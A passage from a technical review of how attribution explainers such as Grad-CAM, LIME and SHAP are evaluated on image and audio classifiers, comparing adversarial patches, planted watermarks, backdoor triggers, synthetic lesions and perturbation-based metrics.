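With a patch, only the pixels inside it have changed, so Subramanya and colleagues argue that the cause of the wrong label must be there and that a reliable explainer "should definitely highlight the patch region". (Lin and colleagues are more careful and call the critical region "largely known" in advance.)

Subramanya and colleagues write that when a perturbation covers the whole image, a failure does not necessarily show that the explainer is wrong. A perturbation that can change every pixel may create real evidence for a class in a new place, and then the map should move. In their tests of such perturbations, they drew boxes around the bright areas of Grad-CAM's maps for the original label. The boxes failed to match the object in 66.68% of clean photographs and 67.74% of photographs after a standard attack. An attack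 that also targeted the map raised this to 76.02%.

The argument about patches also has a gap. If a patch only weakens the evidence for other classes, a correct Grad-CAM map for the new class would leave it dark. This is a serious possibility for the study's untargeted patches, which only had to change the network's original label. Once that label loses support, the second-ranked class can become the prediction because of evidence in the rest of the photograph. Ordinary untargeted patches did receive less heat than targeted ones (50.87% against 76.26%), as we would expect if some of them worked this way.

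For targeted patches, Subramanya and colleagues also computed occlusion maps for GAIN. Ordinary patches received 80.44% of the heat in these maps and optimised ones 31.59%. They describe the optimised patches as hidden from occlusion as well, but 31.59% is nearly four times the patch's share of the image. The target's score evidently depended on the patch, and Grad-CAM, which gave the patch only 3.2% of its heat, failed to show this. Such patches can't fairly rank explainers against one another, because they were optimised against Grad-CAM and the effect only partly carried over to occlusion.

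### Attacks that change only the explanation

In all these tests the label changes, and a good explanation has to change with it. Other attacks change the explanation but not the label. In those cases the evaluator expects the explanation to stay the same and counts any change against the explainer. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (2021) studies attacks on explainable models when a person is also checking the result. Which attack would deceive that person depends on factors such as the type of problem, the person's expertise and the purpose of the explanation.

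In *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, for example, Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026) attacked three detectors of AI-generated music on 100 recordings. They tried to shift the maps produced by Grad-CAM and by layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output's score back through the network layer by layer. A model of human hearing penalised changes that people would probably notice. The altered recordings had a median score between 3.77 and 4.43, depending on the detector, on PESQ, an automatic measure of sound quality that runs from −0.5 to 4.5. A standard attack on the maps, without the hearing model, scored about 2.8.

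Kitłowski and colleagues then ranked the detectors by how easily the maps could be moved without changing the label or spoiling the sound. A transformer called AST was the most vulnerable, followed by the convolutional network and then SpecTTTra. This ranking doesn't support their conclusion that attention-based networks are easier to steer than convolutional ones, because SpecTTTra also relies on attention. They base that conclusion on the direction in which the maps moved. The tables give ranks and sound quality but not how far the maps moved, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

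The finding is worrying for someone who audits a detector by looking at its maps, whatever the reason for it. It is weaker as evidence of unfaithfulness, because a model can give two inputs the same label through different computations. In the linear classifier with margin $3a + 2b - 4c$, the inputs $(1, 0.6, 1)$ and $(0.8, 0.9, 1)$ both have a margin of 0.2. With a zero baseline, the correct attributions to $a$ and $b$ are 3 and 1.2 for the first input but 2.4 and 1.8 for the second, so an explanation that stayed the same would be wrong for at least one of them.

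Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object to tests of stability on related grounds. Such tests usually take it for granted that two inputs are similar for the network if they look similar to people. In one of their examples, random noise of at most 0.05 per pixel value made a network misclassify about half the copies of an image, and noise of at most 0.06 made it misclassify 85%. If a network is that sensitive, changes in the maps may reveal more about the network than about the explainer. They propose to compare explanations only for inputs $\tilde{x}$ that are close to $x$ and also get nearly the same score $F_y$ for the predicted class:

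$$|F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde{x})| \le \delta, \qquad \lVert \tilde{x} - x \rVert_2 \le \rho$$

This is an improvement because it excludes copies whose score has clearly changed. It doesn't solve the problem in the linear example, where the two inputs have identical margins but different correct explanations. Kiourti and colleagues present their measure as a test of robustness, and it would be a mistake to use it as a test of faithfulness.

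Maps can also change a great deal under attack for reasons unrelated to the label. *Attention, Please! Adversarial Defense via Activation Rectification and Preservation* (2018) compared LIME's top eight segments before and after attacks on photographs. The average intersection over union was 0.413 when the attack succeeded and 0.442 when it failed. Most of the change in LIME's explanations happened whether or not the network changed its answer, and some of it may be due to LIME's random sampling. A different map after an attack is therefore not enough to show that the explainer has detected what changed the label.

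### Why LIME comes first in some tests and last in others

LIME took part in all the main comparisons with attacked inputs, and its results look contradictory:

| Test | Attack | Score | LIME's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Göpfert and colleagues | faint, in one region of similar colour | overlap, with explanations of equal size | first of 3 |
| Lin and colleagues | visible patch | overlap, sizes not matched | last of 4 |
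| Gevaert and colleagues | visible patch | overlap, with explanations of equal size | behind Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP |
| Praher and colleagues | faint, over the whole sound | label-flip rate | below the magnitude baseline |
| Hoedt and colleagues, superpixels | faint, over the whole photograph | label-flip rate | first of 13 |
| Hoedt and colleagues, rectangles | faint, over the whole photograph | label-flip rate | not first on any network |

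The last two rows are the most informative pair because only the segments differ between them. With the same networks, attack and score, changing the segments was enough to remove LIME's lead.

Most other pairs of rows differ in several ways at once. Lin and colleagues used a different attack, network and set of competitors than Göpfert and colleagues, and a score that depends on how large a region each explainer marks. Region size can't be the whole reason for LIME's poor result with patches, though, because Gevaert and colleagues matched the sizes and LIME still didn't lead. The blocky format of its maps can't be the whole reason either, because KernelSHAP's maps are blocky too and did very well. KernelSHAP differs from LIME mainly in how it weights the altered copies. Lin and colleagues also found that SHAP scored higher than LIME on patches of every size. In both patch studies, then,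 a close relative of LIME did better than LIME, and an explainer's settings may matter as much as which explainer is used.

Whether LIME scores above or below the magnitude baseline depends partly on the attack. The attack on audio made this baseline much harder to beat than the attack on photographs did, which explains much of the audio result.

Part of the ranking stayed the same when the attack changed, since LIME, guided backpropagation and plain gradients finished in that order on Inception v3 in both the region test and the superpixel test. However, both tests use regions based on colour or appearance, so the agreement may not extend to regions of other shapes.

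### How far evaluation metrics agree

An explainer that passes one test of faithfulness may not pass another, because the tests don't all seem to measure the same quality. Gevaert and colleagues compared 13 metrics, including Impact Coverage, deletion and insertion, using 14 explainers and eight image datasets. For each explainer, they correlated the scores that two metrics gave it across images, then averaged the correlations over the explainers. Most of the average correlations were fairly low.

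This means that the metrics disagree about which images an explainer explains well. The study found that they also disagree about which explainer is best, in the split between explainers with coarse maps and those with fine-grained ones.

Noise could produce low correlations even between metrics that measure the same thing. If half the variance in each metric's scores were random, two such metrics would correlate at only 0.5. Noise is unlikely to be the main reason here, because different versions of the same metric correlated much more strongly. On ImageNet, two versions of deletion, one replacing pixels with a constant and the other with a blur, correlated at 0.87. Insertion with a constant and insertion with random values correlated less, at 0.54. Gevaert and colleagues conclude that the metrics probably measure different properties of a map, which fits the evidence, but they do not say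 what those properties are.

Which method does better also depends on the dataset. DeepSHAP averages the maps of DeepLIFT, an explainer that needs less computation, over several reference images. DeepSHAP did better than DeepLIFT on 60% to 80% of ImageNet photographs according to most metrics, but DeepLIFT did better on the majority of handwritten digits according to almost all metrics. Someone who relied on the digit results would have chosen the wrong method for photographs.

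A good score on Impact Coverage is evidence that an explainer can locate a patch on photographs and networks similar to those tested. It is weak evidence that the explainer would do well on deletion, and there is no agreed metric for deciding whether Impact Coverage or deletion deserves more weight.

### Inputs that the attack can't change

A score on attacked inputs also excludes every input on which the attack failed. Praher and colleagues chose the settings that changed the most predictions on separate songs, but their attack succeeded on only 28.4% of excerpts with spectrograms and 60.5% with sound waves. A stronger attack would probably have changed more predictions, so these percentages describe this attack and its limits rather than the excerpts.

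The remaining excerpts are likely to be different. In a linear model, limiting the change to each input value also limits how far the attack can raise the margin, so the attack succeeds only if the old label's lead was small enough. The test would then include only the excerpts about which the network was least certain, and it wouldn't measure how well the explainer does on confident predictions.

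Further selection left Hoedt and colleagues with only 52 excerpts in the test with one altered segment. If they drew ten excerpts per song and direction from the 16 test songs, as Praher and colleagues had done, they started with 320. Combined with the success rate of 28.4%, this would mean that the result applies to roughly one excerpt in twenty.

With photographs, Hoedt and colleagues obtained between 49,846 and 49,925 adversarial examples from 50,000 images, depending on the network, so very few images were left out. Selection becomes a problem again when the attack must stay inside a region, as in the test by Göpfert and colleagues, where many attempts failed.

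An evaluator can measure how serious the selection is without running a new attack. One way is to compare the network's confidence on the inputs that the attack changed with its confidence on those it didn't. Another is to run a test that needs no attack, such as deletion, on both groups and check whether the explainers rank in the same order in each.

### Do perturbations use the network's ordinary features?

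Even if every input could be attacked, the network might process attacked inputs abnormally, and an explainer's score on them would then reveal little about ordinary predictions. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) make the main argument against this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that images contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that predict the label. Networks learn these patterns because training rewards anything predictive, and attacks work by altering them.

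For two classes labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is a function $f(x)$ that gives a number for each image. It is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and non-robust if a small permitted perturbation $\delta$ can reverse this:

$$\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\min_{\delta}\, y\,f(x + \delta)\Bigr] < 0$$

Their best-known experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They perturbed each training photograph until a network gave it some other label, and stored it under that label. To a person, nearly all the photographs in the new collection are mislabelled. They trained a fresh network on this collection and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It got 63.3% right when the new labels were random, and 43.7% when each class got the next class's label. Guessing would give 10%. The second result is more convincing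 because the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong label, so the network must have learned from the perturbations.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too*, published the same year, Nakkiran replied that this isn't true of all perturbations. He constructed some that changed one network's label but rarely affected other networks trained on the same task. A new network trained on photographs with these perturbations learned almost nothing about ordinary photographs. Some attacks therefore exploit quirks of a single network, which the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues doesn't rule out.

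In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that non-robust features were of little use to methods that learn from images without labels. They regard these features as shortcuts that depend on how a network is trained. This is a good objection to the idea that non-robust features are as useful as visible ones. It is a weaker objection to tests of explainers, because a faithful explanation of a classifier's output has to show any shortcut the classifier takes.

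Nakkiran's reply matters more for these tests, and it suggests checking whether a perturbation also changes the labels that independently trained networks assign. If it does, it probably uses a pattern that all of them learned from the data. If it affects only the network under study, it more likely uses a quirk of that network. The check would take little extra work for the attacks by Hoedt and colleagues, who already had five networks trained on the same photographs. A perturbation that failed the check would still be relevant to that network's wrong answer, but there would be less reason to extend results from attacked inputs to ordinary ones.

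Even if the attack uses ordinary features, the inference also assumes that the explainer is about as good at finding them on attacked photographs as on ordinary ones. This assumption gets less attention, and there are reasons to doubt it. On an attacked photograph, the visible content supports the old label while faint patterns support the new one. On an ordinary photograph, both usually support the same label, so an explainer can highlight the right region even if it detects only the visible evidence. A low score on faint perturbations may therefore exaggerate how often an explainer picks the wrong region on ordinary photographs. A score on visible patches can understate it, because a patch packs strong evidence for one class into a small area, which few ordinary photographs do.

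A failure on faint perturbations that pass Nakkiran's check still matters. If a network's ordinary predictions depend on such patterns, an explanation method that can't find them in a test will probably miss part of what those predictions depend on, even where its map looks right.

### What the experimenter still has to decide

Evaluating with masks relies on somebody's judgement of what should matter in a picture. With attacks, somebody must judge which attack is a fair test. This judgement is easier to overlook because it is made by choosing settings such as the target label, the number of segments and the position of a patch. For example, an explainer that only outlines objects would fail with patches in a corner but pass with patches on the object.

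Anyone with the code can change these settings and measure the effect. This is an advantage over masks, which need new annotations to reflect a different idea of what should matter. Being able to change the settings only helps if evaluators publish results for several of them, as Hoedt and colleagues did for the type of segment.

Gevaert and colleagues propose a procedure that relies more on data to select metrics. The evaluator runs many metrics on a small sample, drops those that rank the explainers inconsistently, and keeps one from each group of metrics that largely duplicate one another. In their ImageNet example, they used 64 photographs and dropped every metric with a Krippendorff's alpha below 0.3. The evaluator still has to choose the cut-off, and selecting for consistency favours Impact Coverage, whatever the reason for its consistency.

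In that example, Grad-CAM did better than DeepSHAP on most of the remaining metrics, but DeepSHAP was far ahead on two. One removes whole segments in order of importance and records how the class score falls. The other counts how many top-ranked pixels have to be removed before the label changes. A developer has reason to prefer DeepSHAP for finding out what would change the label, and Grad-CAM, which needs much less computation, for mapping many images quickly.

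## Other kinds of ground truth that need no annotators

An adversarial attack searches for a change to the input that alters a trained network's prediction. An evaluator who can train the network can instead decide in advance which part of the input it will have to use. That part then serves as the ground truth, without any annotation. The difficulty is making sure that the network uses it, because a network whose training data contain two clues to the label may rely on either.

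### Making a planted feature indispensable

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, solve this problem by making the other clue worthless. Suppose an experimenter adds a watermark to every X-ray that shows cancer. A network could ignore the watermark and diagnose from the tissue. Zhou and colleagues therefore reassign the labels first. In a two-class dataset, each image keeps its label with probability $r$ and otherwise gets the other one. Only then do they add the watermark, following the new labels. The expected accuracy of a network that ignores the watermark can't exceed

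$$p^* = \max(r,\, 1-r)$$

With $r = 0.5$, the original content of an image carries no information about its new label, so a network that uses only this content has an expected accuracy of at most 50%. A network that gets 95% of the test images right must be using the watermark, since the probability of scoring that high by luck on 200 images is about $10^{-44}$.

The reference region has to include every place that a network could use to predict the label. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones at the bottom, a network may use only the top edge and output "negative" when there is no watermark there. A map that highlights the empty top edge in a negative image is then correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore accept attribution anywhere in what they call the joint effective region, which includes all the places that any of the alterations could affect.

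Zhou and colleagues tested this on photographs of birds, with 100 ResNet-34 networks that each learned to separate two similar-looking species with completely random labels. The planted feature was a watermark, blur, pixel noise, or a shift in brightness or hue. For the 70% of networks with a test accuracy above 95%, they computed the mask share, using the altered region as the mask, and expected it to be close to 100%. SHAP did best of the five explainers, with an average of 69% for regions that covered 40% of the image. An evenly bright map would have scored 40%, so SHAP gave a pixel inside the region about 3.3 times as much attribution as a pixel outside it. This helps locate the planted feature, but nearly a third of the attribution fell elsewhere.

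Some of this third may not be a mistake. Expecting 100% assumes that the altered pixels alone are enough for the same accuracy, which is plausible for a watermark but not for a shift in brightness. Suppose the brightness $b$ varies from photograph to photograph, and the altered area has brightness $b + 0.1$ in positive images and $b$ in negative ones. The area's brightness alone then predicts the label poorly, and a network can do much better by subtracting the brightness of the surroundings. The surroundings don't correlate with the label, but the network depends on them, so a correct explanation has to give them some attribution.

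The watermark results are therefore the most convincing. SHAP's mask share for watermarks rose steadily as the networks became more accurate during training, as it should, while most other combinations of explainer and feature showed a weak or noisy trend. Explainers also tended to detect the presence of a watermark better than its absence. The same difficulty arises in explaining "no singing" when that is a detector's default output.

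In a version for text, Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The network reached an accuracy of over 97%, so it must have used the articles. Its attention weights determine how much each word's position contributes to its summary of the review. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, which is good evidence against reading attention weights as an attribution map. The attention layer may still have used the articles, however. An earlier layer had already mixed information from neighbouring words, so a high weight on a noun may pass on information about the article before it.

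### Objects pasted into scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, settle for weaker knowledge. They establish which of two networks depends more on a region, without claiming to know exactly how much either one does. They pasted objects from ten classes, such as dogs and backpacks, into scenes from ten classes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, and made 1,000 images of each combination. One ResNet-50 network learned to name the object and another learned to name the scene, from the same 100,000 pictures. They then removed one part of the images at a time:

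| Network learned to name | Complete images | Objects on grey | Scenes without objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| the object | 91.1% | 93.1% | 9.7% |
| the scene | 94.0% | 9.8% | 95.5% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy, so each network evidently relied on its own part of the picture. A good explainer should give the dog more attribution for the first network than for the second. The difference was largest for TCAV, which scores whole concepts such as "dog" instead of pixels, and Grad-CAM's was nearly as large.

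Yang and Kim also trained ten scene classifiers, with dogs appearing in one scene class in the first classifier's training data, two in the second's, and so on up to all ten. The dog is a useful clue to the scene if it appears only in bamboo forests, but not if it appears in every class. Zhou and colleagues object that a network could ignore the dog even when it appears in only one class, because the scene alone identifies the class. They found this kind of problem in a dataset that Adebayo and colleagues built in 2020, in which dogs and birds appeared on backgrounds that matched the label perfectly. A network trained on it was accurate when shown the animal alone, the background alone, or both.

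The objection is right about the design, but Yang and Kim also removed the dogs from pictures of bamboo forests and measured each network's accuracy again. It fell by 14 to 21 percentage points when dogs had appeared in one to six of the scene classes during training, and by at most 2 points when they had appeared in seven or more, so some of the networks did use the dog. But the ten networks fall into two groups rather than along a gradual scale, so correlating an explainer's scores with these drops mainly shows whether those scores separate the two groups.

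Another of their tests is close to the reverse of an adversarial attack. They computed a dog-shaped pattern that is plainly visible in the image but leaves the network's output almost unchanged. An explainer fails on an image if its average attribution to the region the pattern covers changes by more than 10% when the pattern is added. Most explainers failed on over 80% of the images; the exceptions were Grad-CAM and plain gradients. The test requires no retraining and works on any network whose gradients are available.

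The test is well founded for the region's total effect. Hiding the region in both images leaves almost the same picture, so it must change the output by almost the same amount in each. But Yang and Kim discarded negative attributions. If the pattern contains strong evidence both for and against the class, and the two cancel out, a correct map will have larger positive values than before and will fail the test.

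### Hidden triggers

Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, take their ground truth from research on backdoors. A network with a backdoor classifies ordinary images normally but outputs a label of the attacker's choice when a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in the image. The attacker creates the backdoor by adding stamped images with the wrong label to the training data. If $\Delta$ is the trigger and $M$ is a mask that is 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere, the stamped image is

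$$x' = (1 - M)\,x + M\,\Delta$$

As with an adversarial patch, the experimenter has a clean copy of each image and knows exactly where the change is. But the trigger works because the network was trained to respond to it, so it can be as simple as a grey square, and images stamped with it look like some of the training images.

Lin, Lee and Celik trained 36 such networks based on AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50. Half had a single trigger, a grey square with sides of 20, 40 or 60 pixels. The others had eight triggers, each for a different label. For each of seven explainers, they drew a box around the brightest part of the map and computed its intersection over union with the trigger. They then restored the clean pixels inside the box and recorded how often the correct label came back, which they call the recovering rate.

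The more reliably a trigger works, the more confident we can be that it caused the label. Single triggers produced the intended label in 82% to 100% of the stamped images, but with eight triggers the rate ranged from 36% to 99%. The evaluation used only images in which the trigger had worked, so for some networks it covered a selected minority, as also happens when adversarial attacks often fail. Some results may also come from very few images. All seven recovering rates are multiples of one quarter for one network and of one seventh for another, which suggests samples of about four and seven images.

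No explainer had the best overlap on all networks. LIME had the highest recovering rate on 14 of the 18 networks with eight triggers, often 100%, but its average overlap on these networks was only between 0.13 and 0.70. The recovering rate does not penalize marking too much, since a box around the whole photograph would restore everything. LIME's boxes were probably smaller than that. If a trigger of 20 by 20 pixels lies entirely inside a box and the overlap is 0.17, the box covers about 2,350 pixels, or less than 5% of a 224 by 224 pixel image. Such a box would still help someone find the trigger, despite its low overlap.

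In one example on AlexNet, the box covered nearly all of a small trigger, but restoring the image inside the box didn't bring back the correct label, because the part of the trigger outside it was enough to produce the wrong one. Triggers, like adversarial perturbations, can therefore contain more than is needed to change the label.

### Synthetic images and artificial lesions

The experimenter can also design the whole task. Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, trained networks to detect artificial lesions in slices of brain scans. Images in one class had no lesions, while those in the other had two faint round ones, each 10 pixels across and together covering about 0.6% of the image. A second dataset had the same lesions on Perlin noise, a cloudy computer-generated pattern, cut to the outline of a brain.

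Only the lesions distinguish the two classes of images, so average accuracies of 94% on the scans and 98% on the noise show that the networks used the lesions. The networks may not have used both lesions, since finding one is enough to tell the classes apart. Detecting a lesion may also require comparing it with the tissue around it, so some attribution just outside its border could be correct.

Budding and colleagues tested eight explainers on 200 images with lesions from each dataset. Plain gradients did relatively well on both. One version of layer-wise relevance propagation did better on the scans than on the noise, while PatternNet, which also passes a signal backwards through the network, did better on the noise. The lesions and the network architecture were the same, so the difference must come from the background, either directly or because the networks learned different things from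 it. Rankings from artificial backgrounds may therefore not hold for real brain scans. The lesions were artificial even in the real scans, and they may be easier or harder to find on a map than real ones.

Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart (2026), in *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI*, review sixteen ways of building a ground truth for images, including those of Zhou and colleagues and Yang and Kim. They count twelve in which the correct explanation is the element whose presence determines the label. In three others, the designers specify how much each element should matter, or in which direction. One of these tasks is to decide whether the circles or the squares in an image cover more area, and a correct map should be positive on the circles and negative on the squares. That map reflects the rule behind the labels, but a trained network may get the labels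 right by another rule, such as comparing the lengths of the outlines. The remaining benchmark, FunnyBirds, avoids this problem by measuring how the trained network's output changes when a part such as a beak or a wing is removed from a computer-generated bird.

Different explainers came first in the sixteen studies, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues call this lack of consensus "concerning". Some disagreement is expected, because the studies tested different explainers on different networks. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also suggest that explainers which never come first may be unreliable, but this doesn't follow. Their review covers 32 explainers and sixteen studies, so if every study has one winner, at least half of the explainers will never come first, however good they are.

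Five of the sixteen approaches use mosaics, usually four images arranged in a square. If one photograph shows a dog, a correct map for "dog" should highlight that quarter of the mosaic. This works with any collection of photographs and, in its basic form, with an existing network, so it's the closest alternative to adversarial perturbation. But the guarantee is weaker, because a lawn in the photograph of a cat may also raise the score for "dog", and a map that highlights the lawn would then be correct. The review reports that Rao and colleagues solved this problem by modifying the networks so that the predictions for different classes could not influence one another. The evaluator then knows more about what caused a prediction, but is no longer testing the original network.

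### Letting the explanation choose where to perturb

All the approaches so far give the evaluator a region to compare with the map. Two other tests use adversarial perturbation without such a region. In these tests, the explanation determines which pixels change, or in what order.

Valle, Pimentel and Veloso (2020), in *Assessing the Reliability of Visual Explanations of Deep Models with Adversarial Perturbations*, scale the map so that its values $r_i \geq 0$ add up to 1, and change each pixel in proportion to its value:

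$$x'_i = x_i + \epsilon\, r_i\, \mathrm{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

They look for the smallest $\epsilon$ that changes the label, $\epsilon^-$. Then they do the same with the inverted map, where unimportant pixels have high values, to get $\epsilon^+$. If the map is good, a small change should be enough with the original map and a large one should be necessary with the inverted map, so the score is the average of $\epsilon^+ - \epsilon^-$. On 5,000 photographs, plain gradients had the highest median score on VGG-16 (81), followed by guided backpropagation (43). SmoothGrad came last (16). The first, second and last places were the same on a ResNet.

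The deletion test blackens pixels in the order that an attribution map ranks them, which creates images unlike any in the training data. To avoid this, *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper, 2024) uses much smaller changes. It moves every pixel value up or down by 1, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, in the direction that makes the original label less likely. It then undoes these changes, starting with the pixels that the map ranks highest, and records how quickly the probability of the original label recovers. A faster recovery gives a higher score.

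They compared this score with deletion and two versions of insertion on 15 combinations of dataset and convolutional network. As a check, they included an edge detector, which should rank second to last, and a map of random values, which should rank last.

| | Deletion | Insertion, black start | Insertion, blurred start | Undoing perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector second to last | 3 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
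| Random map last | 2 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Average agreement between rankings (Kendall's tau) | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Steps that move the probability in the expected direction | 65% | 67% | 65% | 97% |

The new score passes the check every time, while deletion mostly fails it. This is a good argument against deletion with black pixels but a weaker one for the new score, because a test can rank random maps last and still be biased toward one kind of explainer.

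Scoring a map by how well it orders perturbed pixels for restoration may favor gradient methods. In a linear model with weights $w_i$, undoing a change of size $\epsilon$ to pixel $i$ restores $\epsilon |w_i|$ of the margin, so a plain gradient map gives the best possible order. The test by Valle and colleagues has the same bias. There the margin falls by $\epsilon \sum_i r_i |w_i|$, where $r_i$ is the relevance the map assigns to pixel $i$, so a map that concentrates on pixels with large gradients needs a smaller $\epsilon$. Deep networks aren't linear, but they may be close to linear over a change of one step in 255. In the ranking by Nieradzik and colleagues, SmoothGrad came first and plain gradients second on all three datasets.

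The same calculation explains the 97% in the table. In a linear model, undoing a harmful change can never lower the margin, so the curve always rises. Nieradzik and colleagues take the smooth rise as a sign that the images stay close to the training data, but the rise could also mean that the network is nearly linear over such a short distance.

Undoing perturbations therefore measures how the output responds to slight changes, while deletion measures what happens when content is missing. An explainer built for the second purpose can do badly on the new score without being wrong. The advantage for gradients also doesn't settle every ranking, since SmoothGrad is first in one study and last in the other. Part of the reason may be how much noise it adds, which strongly affects the result. Nieradzik and colleagues show this with four noise levels for one image. The map they find visually best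 ranks first under their score, while one with grid-like artefacts ranks first under deletion. They count this in favour of their score, although in the same passage they criticise tuning explainers by eye.

### Comparing the approaches

The table uses "familiar" for images that look artificial to people but resemble the network's training data.

| Approach | Tests an existing model unchanged? | Natural inputs? | Guarantees the cause? | Needs retraining? |
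|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localised attack or adversarial patch | yes | no, though faint changes look natural to people | yes, for the change of label | no |
| Attack on the whole input, tested in parts | yes | no, though the changes are faint | yes for the whole perturbation; parts need separate tests | no |
| Reassigned labels and a planted feature | no | altered but familiar | yes, if accuracy exceeds the limit | yes |
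| Objects pasted into scenes | no | altered but familiar | only relative importance, confirmed by removal | yes |
| Hidden trigger | no | altered but familiar | yes, on images where the trigger works | yes |
| Synthetic images | no | artificial but familiar | depends on the task; strongest if only one element separates the classes | yes |
| Mosaic of photographs | yes, in its basic form | natural photographs in an unusual layout | no, only a plausible assumption | no |
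| Perturbation guided by the map | yes | nearly, if each value changes by only 1 | no reference region | no |

Adversarial perturbation has the clearest advantage when someone needs to evaluate explanations of one particular network, such as a diagnostic system already in use. The evaluator needs access to the network but not to its training data, and doesn't have to train another one. Planting a feature means training a substitute network, so it can only show how well an explainer works on that substitute. The substitute may also be easier to explain than the original, because a watermark or a grey square is much simpler than most features a network learns from photographs.

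The drawback of adversarial attacks is that they produce unusual inputs, even when those inputs look ordinary. A change of one step per pixel hardly affects the distribution of colours in an image, and Nieradzik and colleagues cite this as evidence that the image stays close to the original distribution. But on chest X-rays, a single gradient step of this size changed the network's prediction in 95.80% of cases. Random changes of the same size would hardly ever do that, so comparing colours does not detect what makes the perturbed image unusual. Networks with planted features avoid this problem, because the experimenter can test them on the kind of image they were trained on.

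After an attack, it is also less certain which parts of the image cause the new label, because the unaltered parts may be necessary too. With fully random labels and a watermark, the rest of the image contains nothing that could help the network, so it is much more reasonable to expect nearly all the attribution inside the watermarked region.

An evaluator can combine the two approaches. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before explaining a real model, which means training a model that has to use a known feature and checking that the explainer highlights it. An evaluator could discard the explainers that fail this check and then test the others with attacks on the network in use. If an explainer finds the known feature but misses the attacked region, the evaluator can attack the dry-run network as well to find out whether the network or the kind of change is responsible.
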